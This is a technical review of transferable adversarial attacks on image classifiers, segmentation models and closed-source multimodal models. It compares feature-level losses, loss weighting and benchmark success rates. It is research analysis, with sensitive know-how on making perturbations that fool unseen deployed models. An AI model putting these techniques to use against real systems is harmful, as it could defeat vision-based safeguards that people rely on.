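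The Random Patch Attack keeps FIA's loss but, according to Wang and colleagues, blanks out whole patches of various sizes instead of scattered pixels. A picture with 30% of its pixels missing at random still shows every part of the object, whereas a missing patch can hide an ear or a wheel. The copies therefore probably differ more from one another, and the average depends less on any one part of the image.

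BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack) takes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack, to give less weight to features that matter only to the surrogate and more to those that other models share. Like Li and colleagues' regression attack, it uses the whole path of an earlier attack. It also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative factors differently. Wang and colleagues credit this change for BFA's success, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that equal treatment worked best. Because BFA also changes the source of the weights, its overall score cannot show whether treating the factors differently helps.

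Targeted attacks can use the same weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts from an image made by an ordinary targeted attack and fine-tunes its features with two sets of averaged gradients. It uses one set, computed on the altered image, to find and strengthen features that support the target class, and the other to find and weaken features that support the original class. It also blurs the weights slightly across neighbouring positions, because the regions a convolutional network relies on tend to cluster.

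### Weights that change during the attack

FIA computes its weights on the clean image and keeps using them after the image has changed. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recompute them at every step and add them to a running total:

$$w_t=\nu\,w_{t-1}+a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the averaged gradient for the current altered image, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1. The factor $\nu$ sets how much the earlier weights count. The attack uses this Feature Momentum in addition to the ordinary momentum on the pixel gradient.

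At the chosen setting of $\nu=1.1$, old weights grow with each step, so by the tenth step the weights from the first count about 2.4 times as much as the newest ones. At $\nu=0$ the attack uses only the newest weights. At $\nu=4$ the first step's weights count about 260,000 times as much as the last, so the total is practically fixed. Transfer was best with $\nu$ between 1.0 and 1.5 for all four victim models tested, so both the original weights and the later corrections seem useful.

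Compared with FIA, Feature Momentum raised average success by 9.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 10.0 with Inception-ResNet-v2, 4.2 with ResNet-152 and 1.7 with VGG-16. These averages cover nine models, including the surrogate. The VGG-16 gain is small partly because FIA was already at 96%. He and colleagues attacked an earlier layer of Inception-v3 than Wang, Guo and colleagues had, so some of the gain with that surrogate may come from the layer. Feature Momentum also needs far more computation, since it averages 30 gradients at each of its 10 steps, while FIA does so only once.

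Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature attacks amount to a single step in feature space, however many steps they take in pixel space. With fixed weights, this is because the gradient with respect to the features is always $w$, as with ILA's guide, so all the pixel steps aim for the same direction in feature space.

P2FA first changes the features directly, in several steps guided by their importance, and then looks for pixel changes that produce the resulting features. This adds a difficulty, because there may be no image within the perturbation budget that has exactly those features.

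### The benchmark results

Wang and colleagues ran all six attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate under their benchmark's common settings. The table shows average success for each group of victim models, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | Five defended systems (%) | All 12 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss, MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
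| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Neuron Attribution | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Feature Momentum | 71.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Random Patch | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |

These figures differ from the benchmark's published averages, which include the surrogate and do not always match the results in their rows. FIA's published average is 38.6%, but its 13 results average 41.0%. Random Patch's published average is 59.5%, but its results average 60.2%.

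In the benchmark, FIA beats the output loss by only 3 points overall. It gains 13 points on VGG-16 and 12 on MobileNet-v2, loses about 2 each on ViT and PiT, and makes almost no difference on the defended systems. In the 2021 experiments, switching from the output loss to FIA with a ResNet-152 surrogate added 19 points on VGG-16 and 28 on Inception-v3. The benchmark's gain on VGG-16 is not far below that, but its gain on Inception-v3 is less than 3 points. The discrepancy could be due to the different surrogates or to the choice of layer, which FIA is sensitive to.

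BFA's lead over P2FA comes from a few victim models. BFA does much better on ViT, PiT and HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it. P2FA is ahead on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, and the two are within a point of each other on Inception-v3, Visformer and Swin.

The gains on defended systems are also uneven. BFA fools HGD 78.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the output loss, and HGD alone accounts for more than half of BFA's total gain on the five systems. Better weights have so far helped little against adversarial training or randomised smoothing, which combines predictions for many noisy copies of an image. BFA fools the adversarially trained model 44.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the output loss, and randomised smoothing 33.0% of the time, compared with 27.4%.

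A separate test supports the high scores for both attacks. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran BFA and P2FA from three surrogates on their own sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their results were within 5 points of the benchmark's for every undefended victim the two studies share. The next table shows each surrogate's average results across the eight victims.

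| Surrogate | BFA (%) | P2FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16 | 76.2 | 63.5 |

Neither BFA nor P2FA is best throughout. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, P2FA leads by 83.4% to 82.7% in Shaar and colleagues' averages, which include the surrogate, but BFA leads when the surrogate is excluded. P2FA's success depends more on the choice of surrogate. With VGG-16, P2FA fooled ViT only 15.2% of the time, half as often as BFA, and Perturbation Decay had a slightly higher average than both.

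### Weak baselines

Wang and colleagues warn that many papers on transfer attacks make unfair comparisons. New methods often beat the baselines chosen for the paper but lose to older methods that were left out. For example, several attacks that refine the gradient transfer less well than VMI-FGSM, an earlier attack of the same kind from 2021, which keeps the output loss and corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby images. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that compare an attack that transforms the image only with attacks that do not.

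The warning applies to feature losses too. VMI-FGSM averages 48.8% on the 12 victims, higher than FIA, Neuron Attribution or Feature Momentum. He and colleagues found the reverse order with an Inception-v3 surrogate. On eight undefended victims, VMI-FGSM averaged 58.9%, FIA 74.5% and Feature Momentum 84.5%. A paper that used only one of these surrogates could therefore find that weighted features beat a good output-loss attack or that they lose to it, depending on the surrogate.

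Wang and colleagues overstate one result when they write that refined weights consistently outperform FIA. Neuron Attribution leads FIA by less than 1 point over the 12 victims and trails it by 6 points on convolutional networks. The benchmark also doesn't show that weights are necessary. TAP, which measures an unweighted distance and adds an output loss, fools VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than 93% of the time, far more often than FIA does.

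OPS, the benchmark's strongest attack on a single surrogate, uses the output loss rather than a feature loss and applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient. It averages 90.4% on the 12 victims, including 94.8% on the transformers and 82.0% on the defended systems. Shaar and colleagues' own attack also uses an output loss, but it edits a compressed representation of the image instead of the pixels. It beat BFA and P2FA on average with all three surrogates, but it ran for 150 steps and merely penalised changes above 16/255, which the usual budget forbids.

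An attacker can combine random transformations with feature weights. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests with Inception-v3, adding two such refinements to FIA raised its average success rate from 74.0% to 82.4%. The benchmark does not test such combinations, so it does not show whether good weights would improve an attack as strong as OPS.

### Loss, layer or computation?

The benchmark's ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the attacks can also differ in the layer they use, how they alter the image while computing weights, and how they update the pixels. P2FA changes the update the most. The benchmark fixes the number of steps at 10 but not the number of gradients per step, so an attack that averages many gradients at each step uses much more computation than one that uses a single gradient.

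FIA and Random Patch are the most informative pair to compare, because Wang and colleagues' descriptions of them differ only in the shape of the masks. Random Patch transfers 21 points better and does better on all 12 victims. Each attack keeps its own settings, so the layer or the number of masked copies may account for part of the gap. Still, the gap is large for two attacks that minimise the same weighted sum, which suggests that estimating the weights well matters at least as much as using weights at all.

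## How much weight should the feature term get?

No single value of the loss weight $\lambda$ works well in general, because its effect depends on the size of the gradient it multiplies. In the few attacks with published results at several weights, moderate changes in the weight changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. Adding a useful term or choosing a better layer made far more difference.

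### What the weight does to each pixel

When the feature distance is the only term, the signed update discards $\lambda$ altogether. With two terms, each pixel value moves in the direction

$$\mathrm{sign}(\lambda a_i+b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the gradient of the feature distance at pixel value $i$ and $b_i$ is the gradient of the output loss there. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ have the same sign, $\lambda$ makes no difference. If their signs differ, the pixel value follows the feature term only when $\lambda$ exceeds $|b_i|/|a_i|$. The table gives four examples.

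| Pixel value | Feature gradient | Output gradient | Follows the feature term when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | always (the terms agree) |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | λ > 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | λ > 2 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.2 | λ > 20 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.9 has no effect on this step, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 reverses the third pixel value.

A real image has so many pixel values that these reversals blend into a smooth curve. Suppose the two gradients are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If $r$ is the typical size of $\lambda a_i$ divided by the typical size of $b_i$, the share of pixel values that move in the feature term's direction is

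$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan r$$

This is 53% when $r=0.1$, 75% when $r=1$ and 97% when $r=10$. It never falls below half, because two unrelated gradients agree about half the time. The weight therefore has nearly all of its influence within a factor of ten of the point where the two gradients balance. Momentum does not change this, because it divides the combined gradient by its norm, which leaves the ratio between the terms unchanged.

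### Why a weight does not carry over to another distance

The balance point can be at almost any value of $\lambda$, depending on the distance measure. One of ResNet-50's middle layers outputs 1,024 features at each of 14 by 14 positions, or 200,704 numbers. Suppose the clean features have mean 0 and root-mean-square 1, and the attack raises each by 0.1. The table shows each distance and the length of its gradient with respect to the features.

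| Distance | Value | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, summed | 20,070 | 448 |
| Squared error, summed | 2,007 | 89.6 |
| Euclidean distance | 44.8 | 1 |
| Absolute error, averaged | 0.1 | 0.0022 |
| Squared error, averaged | 0.01 | 0.00045 |
| Cosine distance, flattened | 0.005 | 0.00022 |

An attacker who replaced summed squared error with cosine distance would have to multiply $\lambda$ by about 400,000 to keep the feature term equally strong. Averaging the squared error instead of summing it would require multiplying $\lambda$ by 200,704. Some software libraries average squared error by default, so two researchers who both report "squared error with a weight of 1" may have run very different attacks. TAP's weight of 0.05 multiplies a Euclidean distance between compressed features, so it is no guide to the right weight for cosine distance.

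The problem also arises between the terms of a single attack. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) combines five losses to attack language models that take several images at once. One is the cosine similarity between clean and altered internal states, averaged over layers, which lies between −1 and 1. Another is the total attention that unaltered tokens (the pieces of text and image the model processes) give to the altered images. If 1,000 tokens each give those images a tenth of their attention, the sum is 100, and with 2,000 tokens it is 200. With fixed weights, the balance between these two losses would therefore change with the length of the prompt.

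Dividing each term's pixel gradient by its own norm before adding the gradients avoids the units problem. The weight then sets the ratio $r$ directly and has the same meaning for every distance measure. This requires a separate gradient computation for each term.

### The balance shifts during the attack

Without that correction, a fixed weight does not keep the balance between the two terms constant. For example, the gradient of squared error grows with the feature shift.

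The usual output loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a class. If the surrogate in an untargeted attack gives the correct class 99% and one other class the remaining 1%, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores has a length of only 0.014. Once the attack has reversed the two probabilities, the length is 1.4. An output term that hardly matters in the first step can therefore be about a hundred times stronger a few steps later.

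### Several layers and an output loss

A weight of one ten-thousandth was enough to nearly double targeted success in Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*. They used the Feature Distribution Attack's small class-probability networks at several layers and added the surrogate's output loss:

$$\max\;\sum_k \lambda_k\left[p(y_g\mid\phi_k(x'))+\eta\,\frac{\lVert\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi_k(x)\rVert}\right]-\gamma\,\ell(f(x'),y_g)$$

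The layer weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and Inkawhich and colleagues made them all equal for simplicity. They set $\gamma$ to $10^{-4}$, and $\eta$ to $10^{-5}$ for ResNet-50 and $10^{-6}$ for DenseNet-121. They used each of these two networks as the surrogate to attack four victims, with a budget of 16/255 and 75,000 attacks per surrogate-victim pair. The table averages the results over the eight pairs.

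| Feature layers | Output loss | Target label (%) | Any error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 18.0 | 89.8 |
| One | Yes | 34.1 | 85.5 |
| Five | No | 36.7 | 93.2 |
| Five | Yes | 46.9 | 90.6 |

An ordinary output-loss attack with momentum reached the target label only 2.2% of the time. Compared with attacking a single feature layer alone, adding the output loss raised targeted success by 16 points, adding four more layers raised it by almost 19, and adding both raised it by 29. Adding the output loss slightly reduced the overall error rate, but that matters little to an attacker who wants a particular label.

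A $\gamma$ this small can have a large effect because the gradient that the output loss competes with is often tiny too. Each small network turns a score into a probability $p$, whose gradient with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$. This equals 0.25 when $p=0.5$ but only about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.0001 or 0.9999. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores has a length of at least about 1 while the surrogate gives the target class almost no probability. Multiplied by $\gamma$, that is also about 0.0001. The output loss can therefore steer the image at the start, before its features resemble the target class, and again once they resemble it almost perfectly. This is a rough guide because it ignores how strongly each score responds to the pixels.

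Inkawhich and colleagues measured how strongly each layer came to resemble the target class, and the results fit this account. Without the output loss, the resemblance was strong in the middle layers of both the surrogate and the victim but fell sharply in the last few. Adding the output loss changed the middle layers little and made the last few resemble the target class more.

The position of an added layer mattered more than the number of layers. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, adding a third layer left targeted success at 22%, but adding a fourth, the closest of the five to the output, raised it to 44%. Adding that same layer gained only 8 points when the objective already included the output loss, so the two seem to provide much of the same information.

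Adding the output loss can also make an attack less successful. In one test, the surrogate had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim only 15 broad ones, such as "bird" and "boat". Adding the output loss to the five-layer attack, with $\gamma$ unchanged, reduced targeted success from 45.5% to about 37%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's class boundaries differ too much from the victim's to be useful. When the surrogate had also learned only 15 or 20 classes, they raised $\gamma$ to $10^{-3}$, and the output loss added 0.4 to 3.1 points to the five-layer attack. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on how the surrogate's classes relate to the victim's, which a real attacker may not know.

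### A weight that changes with each step

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *FSPGD*, compared fixed weights with one that changes during the attack. They attacked segmentation models by minimising

$$\lambda_t E+(1-\lambda_t)\,I,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac tT$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. The external term $E$ is the cosine similarity between clean and altered features at the same position, averaged over all positions. The internal term $I$ compares different positions within the altered image. It is half the average cosine similarity between positions whose features were less than 60 degrees apart in the clean image. Lowering it makes the two wheels of a bicycle, for example, look less alike to the network. The attack starts by minimising $I$ alone and gradually moves over to $E$.

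The surrogates were two segmentation models, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, both built on ResNet-50. The victims were the ResNet-101 versions of the same two models and an older model built on VGG-16. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the three victims, for attacks with a budget of 8/255. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and the average without an attack was 73.7.

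| Objective | PSPNet surrogate | DeepLabv3 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| External term only | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Internal term only | 53.3 | 51.4 |
| External + internal | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| External + 0.5 × internal | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| External + 0.1 × internal | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Weight changes with each step | 19.6 | 19.3 |

The equal mix was slightly worse than the external term alone with both surrogates. The other fixed mixes were slightly worse with PSPNet and slightly better with DeepLabv3, by at most 0.4 points. A standard attack on the model's output left scores of 53.3 and 51.9, and the internal term alone did about as well.

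The changing weight improved on the external term alone by 1.4 points with PSPNet and 2.0 with DeepLabv3. Park and colleagues reported results for what appears to be the same configuration several times, and those results differ by at most 0.3 points, so the improvement is probably real. Nearly all of it came from the ResNet-101 victims. On the VGG-16 model, which resembles the surrogates least, the gains were 0.3 and 0.4 points.

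Park and colleagues believe that the two terms weaken each other when the attack applies them in equal proportion throughout. With a changing weight, the attack starts by separating the features of similar objects and has almost stopped doing so by the end. Their ablation does not test the reverse order, so it is unclear whether this order matters or any gradual change would have helped.

### A sweep on commercial models

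*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* presents FRA-Attack, a targeted attack on multimodal models. The attack adds a weighted local term to the cosine distance between whole-image vectors.

To compute the local term, the attack treats an image's patch vectors as a sequence and separates slow variations from fast ones with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The slowest component is the sum of all the patch vectors and largely repeats what the whole-image vector already contains. The attack therefore keeps only strong, fast components, which reflect how patches differ from one another, and uses optimal transport to match them to the target image's. It also weakens the fast variations in the pixel gradient before taking its sign, on the grounds that these are more likely to be specific to the surrogate.

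The researchers fixed the whole-image weight at 1 and varied the local weight, testing each value on 100 image pairs and three commercial models.

| Local weight | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3 |
| 0.2 (default) | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.7 |
| 1.0 | 63.0 |
| 2.0 | 57.3 |

They conclude that the weight is not critical between 0.1 and 1.0 but that success drops noticeably at 2.0. The first conclusion is reasonable. The drop is less certain, because each average is based on only 300 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of a difference between two averages would be about 4 points, so a gap would have to be nearly 8 points to be unlikely by chance. The largest gap in the sweep, between weights of 1.0 and 2.0, is 5.7 points. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time in a single comparison, and more often somewhere among the ten comparisons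 that five weights allow.

That calculation could be off in either direction. Each altered image was tried on three models, so the 300 trials contain less information than 300 independent trials would. But every weight was tested on the same pairs, which removes some of the variation from the comparison. Changing the random seed moved the attack's results by 2 to 3 points, about as much as changing the weight from 0.1 to 1.0.

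The researchers attribute the drop to the local term overwhelming the whole-image term, which would let the image drift away from the target's overall meaning. They chose the default weight of 0.2 so that the two terms would start at a similar size. If their gradients also balance at that weight, the formula for pixel signs implies that 94% of pixel values already move in the local term's direction at a weight of 1.0, and 97% do at 2.0. That increase seems too small to explain a drop of almost 6 points. But two losses of equal size can have very different gradients, so the gradients may balance at a weight well above 0.2.

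Including the local term has a somewhat clearer effect than adjusting its exact weight. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, the attack averaged 57.4% on the same three models with frequency alignment and 53.6% without it. With that many trials, sampling variation alone would not normally produce a difference this large.

### How far the sweeps can be trusted

In both sweeps, other choices mattered much more than the weight. With PSPNet as the surrogate, Park and colleagues' attack left an average score of 19.6 when it used the best layer and 61.4 when it used the deepest layer they tried. Widening the similarity threshold from 60 to 90 degrees, so that the internal term also separated positions with little in common, raised the score to 36.0. In FRA-Attack, average success on six models ranged from 53.5% to 69.0%, depending on how strongly the filter weakened fast variations in the gradient.

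However, both sweeps combined one cosine-based term with another, so the two terms had similar ranges. An attacker who adds summed squared error to an output loss could easily start with a weight thousands of times too large or too small to balance them, leaving one term with no practical effect. Some attacks are sensitive to the weight even when their terms are on similar scales. The flexible version of ILA, for example, helped only after Huang and colleagues heavily tuned $\alpha$, its weight on length.

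Researchers may also have tuned the weights on the same victims they later reported. Park and colleagues chose the layer and the similarity threshold that gave the best average across their test models, and they compared the different weightings on those models too. Their attack still beat the output-loss attacks on victims trained on a second dataset, of city street images, so its overall advantage does not depend on tuning to one dataset. They tested the changing weight only on the first dataset, so its much smaller gain has not been checked in the same way.

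FRA-Attack tested different local weights on three models that also appear in its main results. The researchers kept the default of 0.2 even though three other weights scored higher, so the choice of local weight can't have inflated the main results. The choice of filter strength could have inflated them, because the researchers adopted the value that did best on the panel of six models, five of which appear in the main results.

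Inkawhich and colleagues came closest to what a real attacker could do. They chose layers on 200 held-out images, with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in victim when ResNet-50 was the surrogate and vice versa, then kept the same layers and weights for the other victims. Adding four layers and the output loss raised targeted success from 19.9% to 54.0% on the two tuning pairs, and from 17.4% to 44.6% on the six other pairs. Most of the gain therefore carried over to victims not used to choose the layers, although two of these belonged to the same family as their surrogate. The rest of the gain was probably specific to the tuning pairs.

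## Does better transfer cost strength against the surrogate?

Some changes that improve transfer weaken the attack on the surrogate, but others strengthen it on both models. Where white-box success falls, it usually falls by only a few percentage points. The success rate may not show that an attack has weakened, because most untargeted attacks, even weakened ones, fool an undefended surrogate on almost every image.

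Huang and colleagues observed that attacks nearly always succeed more often on the surrogate than on unseen models, and inferred that they overfit by exploiting details of the surrogate that other models lack. The perturbation budget is limited, and any part of it used to exploit those details doesn't help against other models. If this overfitting hypothesis is right, an attack that avoids those details should transfer better but do less damage to the surrogate.

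This could mean any of three things:

- Adding a loss term that helps transfer lowers white-box success.
- Raising the weight of that term lowers white-box success further.
- Among different attacks, those that transfer better do worse on the surrogate.

These claims need separate evidence. For example, a term might lower every attack's white-box success by two points, even though well-designed attacks outperform poor ones on both models.

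### When a cost is unavoidable

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. Raising the first by the full budget adds 3 to both models' losses. Raising the second by the full budget takes 2 from the surrogate's loss and adds 1 to the victim's. The table shows four possible attacks, with each change given as a fraction of the budget.

| First pixel value | Second pixel value | Change in surrogate's loss | Change in victim's loss |
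|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +5 | +2 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −0.5 | +4 | +2.5 |

The attack $(+1,-1)$ is the strongest possible against the surrogate, so any change that helps it transfer must weaken it there. But an attacker who has reached only $(+0.5,-0.5)$ can move to $(+1,-0.5)$ and do more damage to both models. Improving transfer is certain to weaken an attack on the surrogate only if the attack has already maximised the surrogate's loss, and 10 or 20 signed steps may not be enough to do that.

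A similar argument applies to the loss weight. Let $B$ be the surrogate's output loss and $A$ a term that the attacker adds to improve transfer. Suppose $x_1$ maximises $\lambda_1 A+B$ and $x_2$ maximises $\lambda_2 A+B$, where $\lambda_2>\lambda_1\ge 0$. Each image is the best one for its own weight, so

$$\lambda_1A(x_1)+B(x_1)\ge\lambda_1A(x_2)+B(x_2),\qquad \lambda_2A(x_2)+B(x_2)\ge\lambda_2A(x_1)+B(x_1)$$

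Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(A(x_2)-A(x_1))\ge0$, so $A$ cannot fall when its weight rises. The first inequality then gives

$$B(x_1)-B(x_2)\;\ge\;\lambda_1\big(A(x_2)-A(x_1)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

so the surrogate's output loss cannot rise. An attacker who could solve the problem exactly would therefore never gain output loss on the surrogate by giving more weight to another term. The result doesn't cover an attack that stops short of the maximum. It also concerns the loss rather than the success rate, and it does not show whether the victim's loss rises.

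### Replacing the loss partway through

With the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), better transfer sometimes weakens the attack on the surrogate and sometimes doesn't. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with 10 steps of MI-FGSM followed by 10 steps of ILA's feature loss. They chose the layer for each surrogate without using the victim models. The table shows accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The victim columns average the other three networks.

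| Surrogate | Surrogate, MI-FGSM (%) | Surrogate, ILA (%) | Victims, MI-FGSM (%) | Victims, ILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| SENet-18 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 34.6 | 29.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.5 | 1.4 | 42.2 | 32.4 |

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA cut SENet-18's accuracy from 33.8% to 30.6%, but ResNet-18's own accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%. The attack weakened against the surrogate by a similar amount when SENet-18 was the surrogate. With DenseNet-121, ILA was stronger against the surrogate and all three victims. GoogLeNet gave the largest transfer gain of the four surrogates, with no loss of strength against GoogLeNet itself.

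When I-FGSM replaced MI-FGSM as the first attack, white-box strength again fell against the same two surrogates but not the other two. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 4.3 points and SENet-18's by 5.5, slightly less than with MI-FGSM. But the average accuracy of the victim models fell by 19 points when ResNet-18 was the surrogate and by 13 when SENet-18 was, compared with about 5 points each with MI-FGSM. The amount of white-box strength lost per point of transfer gained therefore varies.

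The weaker attack on the surrogate seems to come from the choice of layer, not from the use of a feature loss itself. Attacks from ResNet-18 transferred best when the loss was applied at the third of its four main stages. When Huang and colleagues applied the same loss at the output layer, ResNet-18's own accuracy fell to 2.3%, lower than under MI-FGSM. For each of the other three surrogates, ILA at a late layer also beat MI-FGSM on the surrogate itself.

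An overly simple class boundary makes ILA transfer poorly from late layers, but this doesn't matter when the surrogate is also the victim. Huang and colleagues also suggest that ILA's simpler loss is easier to optimise. If so, MI-FGSM had not found the strongest attack on the surrogate, and the attack could still be improved on both models.

DeepFool left even more room for improvement because it often uses only part of the budget. Guiding ILA with DeepFool's result lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.7% to 12.9% and the three victims' average accuracy from 88.6% to 46.1%.

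### Adding a reconstruction term

ILA replaces one loss with another, whereas Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, tested adding a term to a feature loss. Their targeted attack, CD-MTA, trains a generator that takes an image to alter and an image of the target class. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

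The main loss, $L_{\text{feat}}$, is the cosine distance between the surrogate's features for the altered image $x'$ and for the target picture $x_g$. A mismatch between the two objects' positions matters less here, because CD-MTA's generator receives the target picture's layout and can learn to place its features at matching positions.

The added reconstruction term has the same form but uses different features:

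$$L_{\text{fr}}=1-\cos\big(E(x'),\,E(x_g)\big)$$

$E$ is the generator's own encoder, which turns a picture into features. The reconstruction term $L_{\text{fr}}$ is lower when the encoder can recover the target's features from the altered image. The generator minimises $10\,L_{\text{feat}}+L_{\text{fr}}$. The reconstruction term does not update the encoder, which has to learn from clean images. The table shows targeted success with and without this term.

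| Surrogate | Surrogate, without (%) | Surrogate, with (%) | Eight victims, without (%) | Eight victims, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 65.81 | 62.94 | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 63.31 | 63.31 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.13 | 52.65 | 28.3 | 28.6 |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the term lowered white-box success by 2.9 points and raised success on every victim model by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Gonçalves and colleagues take this as a sign that the term makes the generator less dependent on the surrogate, which fits the overfitting hypothesis.

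The ResNet-50 results fit less well, because transfer improved slightly more but white-box success was the same to two decimal places. An exact tie is unusual for two separately trained generators. A copying error is possible, since the paper's tables disagree slightly on a few other results. Most of the transfer gain came from two transformers. Success rose from 7.89% to 15.09% on DeiT and from 4.08% to 8.87% on ViT, while none of the six convolutional victims gained much more than 2 points.

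The VGG-19 loss is also less certain than the higher success rates on the eight victim models might suggest. All eight tests used the same pair of generators, so they are not independent confirmations. Retraining a generator with a new random seed can shift its success rate by a percentage point or two, as Zhang and colleagues found with their cosine attack, and Gonçalves and colleagues give only one result for each version.

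The gain in transfer can be much larger than the drop in white-box success. Gonçalves and colleagues also attacked three classifiers trained to recognise models of car, using the generator they trained on ImageNet with DenseNet-121. Adding the reconstruction term nearly doubled average success on the car classifiers, from 8.0% to 15.6%, while white-box success on ImageNet fell by 0.5 percentage points.

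The reconstruction term cannot replace the surrogate. When Gonçalves and colleagues used it alone, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on every ImageNet model, including the surrogate. They chose the weight of 10 on the feature loss by experiment but report results only for that value, so their ablation does not show whether giving the reconstruction term more weight would further weaken the attack on the surrogate.

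### Comparing different attacks

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes attacks with modified objectives, most of which use features. Among these attacks, higher success on the victim models doesn't generally come with lower success on the surrogate, which suggests that good transfer doesn't require a weak white-box attack. The table shows untargeted success for seven of them, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

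| Attack | Surrogate (%) | 12 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 100.0 | 66.8 |
| Interaction-Reduced Attack | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Fuzziness-tuned attack | 100.0 | 32.1 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 68.9 |
| Perturbation Decay | 97.9 | 59.6 |
| Random Patch | 95.1 | 57.3 |
| Neuron Attribution | 84.7 | 36.9 |

P2FA fools the surrogate on every image and transfers well. Neuron Attribution also weights features by importance, but it has the lowest success rate of the seven attacks on the surrogate, and it also transfers poorly. Two attacks do not target features: the Interaction-Reduced Attack, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, and the fuzziness-tuned attack, which rescales the class scores. Both match P2FA on the surrogate but transfer only half as often.

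The benchmark's gradient-based attacks, which keep the output loss but calculate or combine its gradients differently, give the hypothesis more support. Eight of them fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, on every image and average 35% to 51% on the 12 victim models. Six others fool ResNet-50 on 95.5% to 98.8% of images, and five of those six average more than 62% on the victims. In this group, the attacks that fail on a few surrogate images mostly transfer better than those that fail on none.

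However, the strongest transfer attacks lose very little success against the surrogate. MEF, which looks for adversarial examples whose close neighbours also have a high loss, transfers best of the gradient-based attacks, succeeding 99.3% of the time on ResNet-50 and 75.7% on the victims. OPS, the best attack with a single surrogate, reaches 99.8% and 90.4%. The attacks with slightly lower white-box success may transfer well because many of them average gradients over several nearby images, rather than because they fail to fool the surrogate on a few images.

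An attack can do better on unseen models than on its surrogate. DeCoWA, which warps the image locally while computing the gradient, fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.6% of images, but fools the unseen VGG-16 on 98.7% and MobileNet-v2 on 97.7%. Success on the surrogate depends partly on how hard that model is to fool, so the gap between surrogate and transfer success is an imperfect measure of overfitting.

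White-box success varies much more in targeted attacks, but it still predicts transfer poorly. In the benchmark's targeted tests, the attack based on Poincaré distance did far better than the Logit Attack on ResNet-50 but transferred less than half as often. Gonçalves and colleagues, however, compared CD-MTA with three earlier generators, using VGG-19 as the surrogate and classes absent from training, and found that the methods ranked in the same order on the surrogate as on the victims.

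| Attack | Surrogate (%) | Eight victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CD-MTA | 62.94 | 19.1 |
| GAKer | 43.25 | 8.0 |
| CGNC | 3.70 | 0.7 |
| C-GSP | 0.08 | 0.1 |

This agreement is weak evidence about overfitting to the surrogate. CGNC and C-GSP mostly failed because they could not target unfamiliar classes on any model. That would produce the same ranking whether or not attacks that work trade strength against the surrogate for better transfer.

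### Running the attack for longer

More steps let an attack fit the surrogate more closely. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate about twice as often as one-step FGSM but transferred less well to VGG-16. A recent test on face recognition showed no such trade-off.

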